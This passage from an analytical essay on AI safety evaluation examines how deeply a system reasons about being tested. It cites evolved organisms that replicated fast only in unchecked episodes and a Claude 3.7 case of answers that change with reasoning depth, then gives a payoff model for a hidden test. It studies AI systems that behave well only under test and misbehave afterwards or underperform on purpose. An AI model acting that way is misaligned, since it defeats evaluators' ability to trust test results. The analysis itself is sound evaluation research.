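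A system may also act strategically without reasoning about anyone. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved simple digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others. They had no beliefs about the researchers, so their order of belief would have been measured as zero, but they behaved like a misaligned AI that had completed round three. Training could have the same effect on a language model if it penalises misbehaviour only in situations that look like tests.

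### Checking a range of depths

An evaluator who doesn't know how deeply a system reasons can check whether her argument holds at several depths. In the evaluation game, suppose a misaligned AI passes if it completes round three and otherwise fails. If she deploys after a pass, her average payoff is −1 if misaligned AIs pass and +½ if they fail. If she never deploys, her payoff is 0. She should rely on the test only if she thinks the probability that a misaligned AI passes is below one in three.

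Checking only the shallowest and deepest levels of reasoning isn't enough, because a system may behave differently at the levels between them. In the Claude 3.7 example, a model that took the biology test at face value would have answered correctly. One further step of reasoning led towards wrong answers, and another led back to correct ones. Penalties can reverse this pattern, so that only a system that reasons to an intermediate depth behaves well.

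| What the safety argument relies on | If the system reasons more deeply than assumed | If it reasons less deeply than assumed |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI would fail the test | Fails, because the AI passes and then misbehaves | Holds, unless training has made the AI behave well only in tests |
| The AI will avoid a penalty | Fails if the AI works out that the evaluator won't impose it | Fails if the AI doesn't foresee the penalty |
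| The AI cannot tell the test from use | Holds, as long as it still can't tell them apart | Holds |

The single hidden test is an example of the last row. If the misaligned AI misbehaves with probability p each time and the evaluator deploys only after a pass, her average payoff is

½ + ½(1 − p)(1 − 4p).

This is 1 if a misaligned AI never misbehaves, ½ if it always does and ¼ if it chooses its best rate. The lowest possible value is about 0.22, at p = 5/8, so with these payoffs she gains from the test however well or badly the AI reasons. She no longer has to assume anything about its depth of reasoning, but she must assume that it can't recognise the test.
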